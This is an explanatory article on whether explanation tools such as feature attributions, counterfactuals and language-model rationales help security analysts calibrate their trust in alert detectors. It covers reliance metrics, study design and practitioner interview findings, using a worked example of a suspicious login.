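# Do explanation tools change how security experts trust AI? Evidence from analysts, and how regulators' needs differ

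## What are explanation tools, and what does trust mean in security work?

An explanation tool is an interface that shows a person why an AI system produced an output. In computer security, these tools mostly accompany detectors, which are programs that score logins, files or network traffic for signs of attack and raise an alert when the score is high. The alerts go to analysts in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Analysts cannot check everything a detector flags, so they have to decide when to believe it. Vendors and researchers offer explanations in the hope that analysts who can see the reasons for an alert will follow the detector when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The results of studies that test this can differ depending on whether they measure how analysts feel about the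 system, what they do with its advice, or how often they reach the correct decision.

### One alert, from login to response

*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025), a survey and interview study of SOC analysts, includes a short log that makes a good example. At 14:05:31, someone tries and fails to log in as the user jsmith to a company's virtual private network, the gateway for remote staff. Another attempt fails fourteen seconds later. At 14:06:15, an attempt from the same outside address succeeds, and within two minutes the network records show transfers of 10 and then 50 megabytes from that address to an internal machine. Suppose also that the login comes from a country where jsmith has never worked, but on a laptop the company has on record.

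Sensors on the network and on individual machines send their records to a central platform, usually a security information and event management (SIEM) system, where rules and machine-learning models scan them automatically. Some rules are simple. *CORTEX* (2025), which describes a group of language-model agents for handling alerts, lists one criterion that would suit this case: activity in places more than 500 miles apart within a time too short for the journey. A machine-learning detector weighs several such signs at once and outputs a score. In this example, it gives jsmith's login 0.65, and any score above 0.50 raises an alert.

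The alert joins the queue of a Tier 1 analyst, often a junior one, who does alert triage, quickly deciding whether it is a real threat, a false alarm or a case for further investigation. The analyst might check whether jsmith is travelling and whether the outside address is on a list of known malicious ones, then close the alert or escalate it. At Tier 2, a more experienced analyst compares firewall and login records, looks for other affected machines and checks whether the address belongs to a known campaign. *SAIBERSOC* (2020), which presents a way of testing SOCs with injected attacks, also makes Tier 2 responsible for planning containment and recovery, which in this case could mean locking the account and isolating the machine that received the data. Tier 3 analysts hunt for traces of an intruder that no alert caught, examine the machine forensically, rewrite the detection rules and tailor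 the response when an attack threatens critical operations.

The time analysts at each tier have for an alert is less certain than published figures suggest. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) estimates that Tier 1 analysts have about ten minutes for an alert that needs manual work, Tier 2 analysts have up to two hours, and Tier 3 analysts have no fixed limit. Those numbers come from conversations with SOC operators, not timed measurements. *SherAgent* (2026) reports from a user study that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of language models in SOCs, assumes ten minutes for a low-severity alert, with two for triage, five for analysis and three for documentation. It also notes that there is no standard way to measure analysts' effort. If the two-minute triage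 figure is roughly right, an explanation shown at that step has to be useful within a couple of minutes.

### The same alert explained four ways

An analyst who opens the jsmith alert could find any of the following next to it.

| Type of explanation | What the analyst might see |
|---|---|
| Confidence score | Suspicious login: 0.65 |
| Feature attribution | New country +0.35; failed logins +0.25; known device −0.05 |
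| Counterfactual explanation | With a login from a familiar country, the score would have been 0.25, below the alert threshold |
| Natural-language rationale | Two failed attempts came just before a successful login from a country new to this account. The pattern fits a stolen password. Escalate. |

The confidence score barely counts as an explanation, since it repeats the output with a number on it. One SOC manager told Rastogi and colleagues that a figure such as 92% would mean more with some context on how the system arrived at it. A score of 0.65 can be read as a probability only if someone has checked that about 65 of every 100 logins with that score turn out to be attacks.

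Feature attribution gives each input a share of the output. Two common methods, LIME and SHAP, go about it in a similar way, as Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a review of explanation methods for security, describe. The method makes many altered copies of the case, runs the detector on each and fits a simple linear model to the results. The weights of that simple model are the attribution. SHAP weights the altered copies so that the contributions come out as Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. The result is additive:

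f(x) = base value + sum of contributions

The base value is the detector's average score over some comparison set of logins. For jsmith:

0.10 + 0.35 + 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.65

A figure like 0.35 could be an average over the different orders in which features enter the calculation. Suppose the comparison set contains ordinary logins, all from familiar countries and without failed attempts. Leaving the device aside, the detector's score starts at 0.10 and becomes 0.40 when only the country is new, 0.30 when there are only failed attempts, and 0.70 when both are present. The new country adds 0.30 if it enters the calculation before the failed attempts and 0.40 if it enters after them, for a mean of 0.35. The failed attempts add 0.20 or 0.30, for a mean of 0.25. The known device then lowers the score by 0.05 in every case. Together, the two warning signs raise the score by 0.60, while separately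 they would raise it by 0.30 and 0.20. The extra 0.10 comes from the combination, but the attribution divides it between the two features without showing that it exists.

More seriously, the contributions don't show whether the alert is a real attack. The sum is 0.65 whether a thief has jsmith's password or jsmith is on holiday and mistyped it twice, because the inputs are identical. A travel booking or a phone call to jsmith would settle the matter, but neither is among the inputs. The contributions describe the detector's arithmetic, and an attribution can do that with perfect fidelity (match what the model computed) even when the output is wrong. The contributions also don't show whether a new country should carry so much weight. Even the description of the arithmetic can be unreliable. Bhusal and colleagues compared nine explanation methods on security tasks and found that they differed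 widely in which features they credited for a prediction.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the output to change. An analyst might try to work one out from the attribution by subtracting the new country's 0.35 from the score of 0.65, which gives 0.30. The detector would give 0.25, because removing the new country also removes the bonus for the combination. The error is harmless here, but it shows why a tool has to run the model again instead of rearranging the contributions. There is also more than one true counterfactual. Without the failed attempts the score would have been 0.35, which would not have raised an alert either, so whoever builds the tool decides which of the two the analyst sees. The format is still useful for triage because it gives the analyst a fact to check. If jsmith is abroad on company business, the case for the alert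 is much weaker.

The natural-language rationale is the easiest format to read, but it also goes furthest beyond what the detector computed. The input doesn't mention a stolen password. The language model that wrote the rationale added that as a hypothesis, perhaps a good one, and may have worked from the alert alone, without access to anything the detector computed. Fluent text is therefore weak evidence of fidelity. This format is likely to matter more as software does more of the work. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tests language-model agents on the Tier 1 decision. Each agent starts from a single alert, searches the logs for evidence, and then dismisses or escalates the alert. An analyst supervising such an agent would judge a finished case for or against escalation, whereas today the analyst may see only a score.

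### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

All four formats are meant to affect trust, which researchers define in several ways. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on aviation, shipping and industrial control, treats trust as an attitude, specifically the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, namely whether the person follows or rejects the advice. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because workload, confidence in one's own skill and lack of time also affect it.

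In a SOC, whether analysts trust a detector can easily differ from whether they act on its alerts. A Tier 1 analyst may believe the detector's alert about jsmith but close it because forty others are waiting. A colleague may think the detector is worthless but escalate the alert because the SOC's written procedure requires it for any odd login followed by a large transfer. A questionnaire would show that the first analyst trusts the detector and the second doesn't, but the decision log would record the first as rejecting the alert and the second as agreeing with it.

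Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the machine. Lee and See call automation *trustworthy* if it performs efficiently and reliably, and *trustable* if its users can judge its abilities correctly. A more complex detector may catch more attacks but be harder to judge, and Lee and See allow that a simpler, less capable system could sometimes be the better choice. Adding an explanatory chart to the screen doesn't change the detector's accuracy, so any benefit has to come from people using the detector better.

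This is why they advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." People misuse a system when they trust it beyond what it can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. When people trust a system too little, they give up its benefits, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers. In a SOC, over-reliance means following wrong AI advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust or reliance matches the system's reliability, and researchers measure it in several ways that do not always agree.

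Triage requires more than trust that matches a system's reliability on average. Lee and See add two requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely differences in trust follow differences in capability. It is poor when a large difference in reliability produces only a slight difference in trust. Specificity is the degree to which a person's trust attaches to particular functions and modes rather than to the system as a whole. Suppose a detector is right about nearly all malware but fewer than half of its login alerts. An analyst who trusts it "fairly well" across the board could be well calibrated overall and still mishandle the jsmith alert. An explanation is useful if it raises the analyst's trust when an alert is right and lowers it when an alert is wrong.

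The same review gives a reason to be wary of explanations that merely raise trust. People trusted websites more when they had cool colours and a balanced layout. Pilots became more inclined to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. An attribution chart could likewise raise trust by looking thorough, as much for wrong alerts as for right ones.

### Who the explanation is for

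The analyst is only one stakeholder, meaning a person or body with a distinct reason to want an explanation. A developer wants to know whether the detector has learnt a spurious pattern, for instance that every login from one mobile network is suspect. A SOC manager must decide whether the tool is worth its cost and how far staff may act on its output alone. A regulator wants to judge whether the organisation can justify and answer for its automated decisions. The affected person, here jsmith, wants to know why the account was locked and how to get back in. The four formats in the table above suit the analyst fairly well but are of little use to jsmith.

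Security research has focused on a narrower set of people. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) reviewed explainable machine learning for computer security in *SoK* and sorted its audience into model users, model designers and adversaries. They found that 58% of the studies they classified aimed to support model users, yet researchers ran user studies in only 14% of cases. Researchers have therefore often proposed tools for analysts without observing analysts using them.

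### Why security is a hard case

Judging whether an analyst trusts a detector too much requires knowing how often the detector is right, and SOCs have little data on this. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed more than 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 from the SOC of an American supercomputing centre. For the same years, they had forensic reports on only 11 successful attacks, 4 of which the network alerts could not have revealed. For most alerts, the only label is what an analyst decided at the time. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, therefore define an alert's true label separately from the analyst's label. A detector trained on past decisions, or a study that scores it against them, may reproduce the analysts' mistakes.

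Analysts' own reasons are an unreliable substitute. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed twelve full-time analysts six cases from their own SOC. The analysts correctly judged whether the alarm was real in 83% of answers, but only 39% of their explanations gave the root cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence was associated with the quality of the explanation. The sample is small and comes from a single SOC, but the results suggest that a correct decision is not enough to show that an analyst understands the alarm.

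Even the term "false alarm" is ambiguous. If jsmith is on holiday, the detector has matched the pattern it was built to match, but the cause is innocent. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found that practitioners attributed most of their supposed false positives to such "benign triggers". Yang and colleagues classed 49% of alerts as benign triggers and at least another 27% as failed attack attempts. A study that counts benign triggers as errors will rate the same detector far less reliable than a study that doesn't, and an analyst who trusts it will look over-reliant rather than sensible.

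Real attacks are rare whichever definition applies. Yang and colleagues could link about 0.01% of alerts, or 10 in 100,000, to successful attacks. A triage model that caught all 10 and wrongly passed on only 1% of the rest would send the analyst roughly 1,000 false cases along with the 10 real ones. About one escalation in a hundred would be genuine, despite the model's low error rate. An analyst who closed every alert unread would be right 99.99% of the time, so overall accuracy is close to useless here as a sign of good judgement.

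The volume of alerts puts analysts under time pressure. That SOC had nine members and received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day. At ten minutes per alert, even the quietest day would require 4,000 hours of work. Automation therefore has to handle nearly all of the alerts, and analysts read any explanation while others wait in the queue. Familiarity with past alerts is of limited help, since more than half of the alerts that *SherAgent* examined had no precedent.

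Nadeem and colleagues also count the adversary as a user of explanations, someone who studies them to find a model's weak points or tampers with them to mislead the defenders. The counterfactual for jsmith's login shows that the new country keeps the score above the threshold. An attacker who saw it could rent a server in jsmith's own country, score 0.25 and raise no alert. As attackers learn to do this, the detector becomes less reliable at catching stolen passwords, possibly within weeks. An analyst whose trust was well calibrated can then end up over-relying on the detector without having changed how they work.

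## How can trust calibration be measured?

To measure calibration, a researcher needs to know what the person believed or did in each case and whether the AI was right. Many studies record only the first. Researchers usually distinguish trust calibration from appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. But *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that in practice they measure both in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow the AI. An analyst who follows every recommendation gets the highest possible score on that measure, regardless of how many recommendations are wrong.

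### Trust scores, agreement, reversals and accuracy

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice and found little consensus on what to measure. Sixteen studies reported decision accuracy, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, eight reported how often people changed their minds after seeing its advice, and twenty included ratings, such as trust or confidence. These measures can easily move in different directions within one experiment.

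A trust questionnaire records an attitude. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues had people make 16 decisions with an AI's help and then rate four statements from 1 to 7, including "I think I can trust the AI". These ratings describe the AI in general, so they can't show which of the 16 recommendations a person believed. Questionnaire answers also match behaviour only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how far people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations. The self-reports therefore account for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the recommendations (0.425² ≈ 0.18).

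Trust calibration can be measured by comparing how accurate people think an AI is with how accurate it actually is. A higher trust score alone is not evidence of better calibration, because it doesn't measure the AI's accuracy. Suppose a detector is right about 60% of its login alerts, and an analyst's estimate of its accuracy rises from 60% to 85% after a month of reading explanations. If the detector hasn't changed, the analyst now overestimates its accuracy by 25 percentage points. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of gap in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI). They gave each of 418 British adults 15 AI assessments of skin lesions, asked for ratings after every case, and compared the ratings with how well the AI had performed on the cases that person saw.

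The gap between trust and accuracy is a better measure than the raw trust score, but it requires both to be on the same scale. Someone who rates their trust at 5 out of 7 is not claiming that the AI is right 71% of the time. Ventura and colleagues also asked participants about their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, and found that they could barely separate the first from the other two. A small average gap can also hide a lack of resolution, in Lee and See's sense. An analyst who rates every alert 80 out of 100 matches a detector that is right 80% of the time, but doesn't distinguish the alerts that deserve doubt from the rest.

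The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's recommendation. It records behaviour, but it includes cases in which the analyst would have reached the same decision alone. The decision-reversal rate (also called the switch fraction) avoids that problem by counting only cases in which the analyst and the AI disagreed at first, and measuring how often the analyst then switched to the AI's answer. This isolates the influence of the advice but doesn't show whether it improved decisions, since a switch from right to wrong counts the same as one from wrong to right.

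Decision accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, takes the truth into account, but it can rise without any improvement in judgement. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) gives the example of an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. With so large a difference, anything that persuades people to follow the AI more often will raise their accuracy. Every feature that Lai and Tan added made people accept more of the AI's advice, including more of its wrong advice.

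### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The remedy is to split the cases by whether the AI was right and calculate a separate error rate for each group:

over-reliance = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice

under-reliance = correct advice rejected / all correct advice

Suppose an AI recommends closing or escalating each of 100 alerts, and is right 80 times. One analyst reviews the alerts without explanations, and a comparable analyst reviews the same alerts with them.

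| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed (out of 80) | 76 | 60 |
| Wrong advice followed (out of 20) | 16 | 4 |
| Agreement rate | 92% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 76% |
| Over-reliance | 80% | 20% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 25% |

With only two options, rejecting wrong advice always produces the right decision. The first analyst makes 76 + 4 = 80 correct decisions and the second makes 60 + 16 = 76. Judged by accuracy alone, the explanations did harm. But the second analyst was much better at telling good advice from bad, following 75% of the correct recommendations and 20% of the wrong ones. The first followed 95% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones, which is close to following everything.

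Accuracy still falls because correct advice is four times as common as wrong advice. The second analyst rejects 12 more bad recommendations than the first, but also 16 more good ones. If the AI had been right half the time, and each analyst had followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, the first would have been 57.5% accurate and the second 77.5%. An experimenter can therefore make the same explanation look harmful or very helpful by choosing how often the AI is wrong.

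A single score that combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong can hide whether people can tell them apart. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the AI was wrong, though, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations' effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the higher overall score isn't evidence that people got better at distinguishing the two.

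### What the analyst thought before seeing the advice

An over-reliance rate of 80% sounds as if the AI misled the first analyst 16 times. Some of those mistakes may have been the analyst's own. Schemmer and colleagues argue that it makes a major difference, ethically as well as for measurement, whether the AI talked someone out of a correct judgement or merely agreed with a mistake they would have made anyway. To tell these apart, a study has to ask for a judgement before it shows the advice and again afterwards. Schemmer and colleagues then calculate two measures:

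relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first judgements corrected by following correct advice / all cases with a wrong first judgement and correct advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct first judgements kept despite wrong advice / all cases with a correct first judgement and wrong advice

Both run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. Suppose the first analyst's 100 alerts break down like this:

| First judgement | AI advice | Alerts | Followed the AI in the end |
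|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong | Correct | 10 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12 | 12 |

RAIR is 6/10, or 60%, and RSR is 4/8, or 50%. The AI misled the analyst 4 times, and the other 12 cases of "over-reliance" were mistakes that the analyst and the AI shared from the start. The under-reliance rate of 5%, by contrast, understates the problem, because most of the 80 correct recommendations only confirmed what the analyst already thought. Of the 10 that could have corrected a mistake, the analyst rejected 4.

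Published rates are hard to compare partly because researchers choose different denominators. One definition in Raees and Papangelis's review divides the number of correct first judgements that the AI turned into wrong ones by the number of initial disagreements. The first analyst initially disagreed with the AI on 18 alerts, so their over-reliance by that definition is 4/18, or 22%, compared with 80% before for the same behaviour.

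A study needs to measure both RAIR and RSR. A tool that simply makes people follow the AI more often will raise RAIR and lower RSR, so it would look beneficial if only RAIR were measured. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar pattern with explanations that showed comparable examples, which produced higher RAIR than feature attributions alone but lower RSR than no explanation.

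The two measures also miss some changes that explanations may cause. Schemmer and colleagues exclude every case in which the person and the AI agree at first, because they consider a later change of mind to be collaboration rather than reliance. Suppose the second analyst, who had explanations, started from the same first judgements as the first. That analyst initially shared 12 of the AI's mistakes but ended up following only 4 wrong recommendations, so the analyst abandoned at least 8 shared mistakes after seeing the AI's reasoning. The analyst also initially agreed with 70 correct recommendations but ended up following 60, and so abandoned at least 10 correct judgements. Neither RAIR nor RSR includes any of these changes, though these changes make up most of the difference between the two analysts.

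An analyst may follow the AI too often, or follow it on the wrong occasions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) criticises the usual definition of over-reliance for mixing these up. It defines the level of reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI, and compares this with the level a rational decision-maker would choose. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from failing to tell when the AI is more likely than the person to be right. The first analyst in the example has a perfect level of reliance, because the AI was right in 10 of the 18 disagreements and the analyst went with it 10 times. All 8 of the analyst's mistakes, 4 from following the AI when it was wrong and 4 from overruling it when it was right, are therefore discrimination loss.

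The same thing happens with real participants. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow the AI somewhat too often, but correcting that would have gained them very little. They lost far more by accepting its answers on the wrong questions, so telling them to be more sceptical in general would help little.

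Asking for a first judgement also has a drawback. SOC analysts usually see the detector's verdict at the same time as the alert, and committing to an answer beforehand may make them think harder than they otherwise would. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier research in which this step by itself reduced over-reliance, but Guo and colleagues describe an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues that compared the two procedures for predicting re-arrest and found no clear difference in accuracy. The safest course is probably to run some sessions each way and check whether the final decisions differ.

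### What the mistakes cost

All of these rates count one mistake as one mistake, whether it is a missed attack or a wasted ten minutes. Suppose that following wrong advice costs 10 and rejecting correct advice costs 1. For the 100 alerts, the totals are:

without explanations: 16 × 10 + 4 × 1 = 164

with explanations: 4 × 10 + 20 × 1 = 60

The explanations lowered accuracy by four points but cut the total harm from errors by almost two-thirds. They reduce total harm whenever following wrong advice is more than one and a third times as harmful as rejecting correct advice.

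These weights don't suit every SOC. They assume that the AI's errors are recommendations to close alerts about real attacks, and that an analyst who wrongly rejects its advice sends a harmless alert on for investigation. If the AI's errors are false alarms instead, following one wastes an investigation and gets a weight of 1, while rejecting a correct warning lets an attack through and gets a weight of 10. The totals then become 56 without explanations and 204 with them, even though the reliance rates are the same. To decide whether to buy the tool, a SOC manager therefore needs to know which kind of error the AI made, as well as how often analysts over-relied on it.

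The same costs determine when an analyst should act on an alert at all. Let p be the probability that the alert is a real attack. Closing it has an expected cost of p × the cost of a missed attack. Acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Acting is cheaper when

p × cost of missed attack > (1 − p) × cost of false alarm

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of missed attack)

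In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) apply this rule to SOC alerts with a cost ratio of 1:10, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 0.09. The ratio is illustrative, and they also try ratios from 1:5 to 1:20, which give thresholds from about 0.17 down to 0.05. They use the threshold to build a display for analysts, but have tested it only in simulation.

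The jsmith login scored 0.65, far above 0.09. The same login from a familiar country would have scored 0.25, which is also far above 0.09, but it would have raised no alert. If the score is a true probability and a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the detector is failing to flag logins that should be investigated. In the earlier triage example, only about one escalation in a hundred was a real attack. By the same rule, investigating them all makes sense only if a missed attack is more than 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

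Some of the under-reliance that researchers find in security studies may be good judgment about costs. Suppose an AI puts the chance of an attack at 20% and recommends closing the alert because it is probably harmless, but the analyst escalates it. Four times out of five, the alert will turn out to be harmless, and a researcher will record that the analyst rejected correct advice. Yet if a needless escalation costs 1 and a missed attack costs 10, the expected cost is 2 for closing the alert and 0.8 for escalating it, so the analyst was right to escalate every time. An experiment that pays or scores participants by accuracy gives them a reason to ignore those costs.

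### What a sound study needs

The comparison group should get the AI's advice without the explanation. If that group has no detector at all, researchers can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. Schemmer and colleagues made the right comparison when they asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. About half saw only the AI's verdict, and the rest also saw the words that had most influenced it. RAIR was about 39% with the explanations and 30% without them, while RSR and trust scores were nearly the same in both groups. Researchers who relied on the trust questionnaire alone would have concluded that the explanations had no effect.

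Researchers also have to know which of the AI's recommendations are wrong, and they need enough wrong ones to measure over-reliance precisely. With 20 wrong recommendations, a single decision moves the over-reliance rate by five percentage points. Schemmer and colleagues knew which reviews were fake because crowd workers had been asked to write them. Most past SOC alerts have only an analyst's label, which could be wrong. Researchers who inject simulated attacks know what they planted, but this doesn't prove that the remaining traffic is harmless.

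The choice of participants also matters. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers. Someone who has never seen a firewall log can't bring outside knowledge to an alert as an analyst can, for instance by checking whether jsmith is travelling. Professionals are hard to recruit in large numbers, so one compromise is to include trainees and report their results separately. Chowdhury and Tanvir propose a study for future work in which 25 cybersecurity students and 15 practitioners would triage the same alerts under three different displays.

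Getting enough errors to analyse while keeping base rates realistic is harder. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate, but they chose the reviews so that it would be wrong on 8 of the 16 each person saw. This gave them plenty of errors, but people who see an AI fail half the time may reasonably learn to distrust it, so their behaviour may not show how they would treat one that is 86% accurate. The problem is far worse for attacks. Yang and colleagues found about one successful attack per 10,000 alerts, so an analyst would have to read some 200,000 alerts to see 20. No experiment can have people read that many by hand. Researchers can instead compare explanations using a concentrated set of attacks, then plant attacks rarely in a working SOC to check whether the difference remains.

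That second stage would also need to run for a long period. Raees and Papangelis found that most of the studies they reviewed measured reliance in one-off interactions, and they name changes in reliance over time as a research gap. Ventura and colleagues expected participants' calibration to improve over 15 cases, and it didn't, though the participants were members of the public with little time to learn. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each alert would finish 15 in two and a half hours. Over several months, an analyst might learn where the detector tends to fail or stop reading the explanations, and retraining might change the detector. Researchers would need to repeat the measurements at intervals to detect these changes.

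## What do security professionals want explained?

Long studies of reliance in working SOCs are hard to run, and many researchers have instead asked security professionals what they want an explanation to contain. The answers show which questions current tools leave unanswered, though they can't show whether explanations improve decisions. Practitioners have asked fairly consistently for evidence about the incident and advice on what to do next, but they agree much less on how much they want to know about the model.

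### Checking the model and understanding the attack

In an early attempt to show analysts explained alerts, Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten people who worked in or supported a single SOC for their 2022 paper, *Towards XAI in the SOC*. They first wrote a conventional signature, a rule that raises an alert when traffic matches a known pattern. Theirs was meant to detect a port scan, in which an intruder probes a machine for ways in, and raised an alert when one address sent more than 50 packets in a second. They then trained a small neural network on a public dataset to detect the same kind of reconnaissance, and explained its alert with LIME and with SHAP. For each method, participants saw a table of the three highest-scoring features, a summary of the training data and a short text on how to read them.

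The participants found the signature alert detailed and easy to understand, which is unsurprising, since most already worked with such alerts. They thought the machine-learning alert required more knowledge, and as a group they didn't think either alert was faster to analyse. One participant was more enthusiastic, because SHAP and LIME pointed to values they would never have thought to check. For example, the top feature in the SHAP table was a protocol value meaning that an IPv6 packet has no further header. That value may be a useful sign of scanning, or a quirk of the dataset that the network learned. The interviews couldn't settle this, because they didn't have participants judge a set of alerts and then check those judgements against the right answers.

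Besides explanations of single alerts, many of Eriksson and Grov's participants wanted to understand the whole model, in more depth than SHAP and LIME allowed. The researchers had expected analysts to care only about single alerts, and had regarded the model's workings as a matter for data scientists. Asked what makes a good alert, participants said they wanted to know what had triggered it, what they could do about it, which traffic was internal and where the sensor sat in the network. They also wanted the past performance of the signature or model, which bears directly on trust calibration. An analyst who knows that only one in ten of a detector's login alerts was real has good reason to check jsmith's travel plans before locking the account.

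Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed a more varied group for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. They recruited 18 practitioners between November 2021 and September 2022 and spoke to each for about an hour. Only two were security analysts. Seven were managers, and the others were engineers, developers, researchers and one penetration tester, who attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The interviewers described four kinds of explanation, using tasks the participant knew, and asked whether each kind would help.

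| Explanation | Example | Thought it would help (of 18) | Had encountered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | The file contacts a known attack server | 15 | 3 |
| Prediction confidence | The file is malicious with 90% confidence | 14 | 7 |
| Similar examples | The file resembles three known malware files | 16 | 3 |
| Highlighted history | The file appeared in earlier attacks | 16 | 4 |

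Almost all the security professionals liked almost every kind of explanation. Sixteen welcomed similar examples, but only three people reported having seen them in a security tool, so most of the 16 were imagining the benefit.

Ten participants wanted explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted them to understand the event it had detected. Highlighted features can help with both, since they can show a developer that a detector has learnt the wrong pattern and show an analyst where to start looking. Prediction confidence helps only with checking the model. Six participants would have used it for that, and nobody mentioned using it to understand an attack. Participants also disagreed on how to use it. One manager proposed manually investigating anything below 70% certainty, while a researcher said a figure like 72% makes security people nervous because they want to be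 either right or wrong.

Mink and colleagues conclude that researchers have put most of their effort into explanations for checking models and too little into explanations of events. In the jsmith alert, for example, an attribution of +0.35 for the new country accounts for part of the score, but the analyst still has to find out which other machines the outside address has contacted and decide whether to block it. Participants wanted help with this work. They asked for timelines, links to earlier incidents and similar cases from their own network. They wanted cases from the past few months because attackers' methods change.

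Some professionals also saw dangers. An engineer worried that a wrong explanation could convince an analyst that a real attack was a false alarm. One manager wanted to know which addresses and ports to block, but thought such advice was riskier than a general explanation because a wrong step can make matters worse. Another manager saw little need for such advice because their SOC already had playbooks (response procedures that its leadership had reviewed), and a tool's suggestions might contradict them.

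### Managers who must answer for the AI, and colleagues who have used it

People who run security teams have further reasons to want explanations. For *Navigating Autonomy* (2024), Roch, Sievers and colleagues interviewed 27 experts from 23 organisations between November 2023 and January 2024. Sixteen were chief information security officers, and the group averaged 15 years of experience. Most decided how to use AI tools rather than triaging alerts, although some did operational work when necessary.

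The professionals' trust in AI depended on human oversight, experience with the tool and transparency. Most said they trusted AI, often conditionally, and seven said they didn't. One described the right approach as "never trust, and verify". By transparency they meant knowing which factors had led to a result, what data the model had been trained on, how it stored the data they entered and who might gain access to that data. They also needed results they could justify to management and legal authorities. Such an explanation has to satisfy someone who never saw the alert, so it may need to include a record of the model and the evidence, even though that detail would slow an analyst down during triage.

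How much freedom the experts would give an AI depended largely on what a mistake would do and whether they could undo it. Many would let it configure a firewall and tell them afterwards, but wanted to give approval before it isolated machines during a major incident. Approval takes time, however, and one participant noted that ransomware can go from first infection to outbreak in under an hour. Roch and colleagues warn that experts who insist on checking everything will lose much of the benefit of automation. It's also unclear what trust means for an expert who verifies every output, since they are relying on their own check, whatever they answer on a trust questionnaire. An explanation could make checking faster or show which outputs don't need it, though the interviews could not test either.

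Professionals also look to their colleagues for this kind of help. *Social Transparency in Network Monitoring and Security Systems* (Soroko, Savino and colleagues, 2023) studied an approach that shows users how their peers dealt with an AI system's earlier outputs. Twelve system administrators, who run and secure computer networks, worked through a scenario with a mock-up of an AI firewall. They were sceptical of AI and wanted to understand how it worked. Information about colleagues' decisions could help them, but only if it came with relevant context and met their quality standards.

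In the jsmith example, a note that a colleague closed the same alert in March because jsmith was at a conference gives the analyst something to check. A count of four earlier closures alone gives much less, but one engineer in Mink and colleagues' study wanted something similar. This engineer would have turned to other alerts first if 50 experienced analysts had not prioritised a certain type. That works well if the 50 were right, but showing past decisions can also spread one analyst's mistake to the whole team.

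### What analysts at each tier want

The largest body of evidence on SOC analysts comes from two papers by one research group. In the smaller one, *Survey Perspective*, Rastogi, Dhanuka and colleagues (2025) asked security professionals about their tools and showed them two mock dashboards. Most had little or no experience of SHAP, LIME or similar methods. The features they valued most included confidence scores, links from an alert to known attackers or past incidents, and charts of feature contributions. The survey drew 236 responses, but people had used generative AI to write some of them, so three graduate researchers had to decide which to keep.

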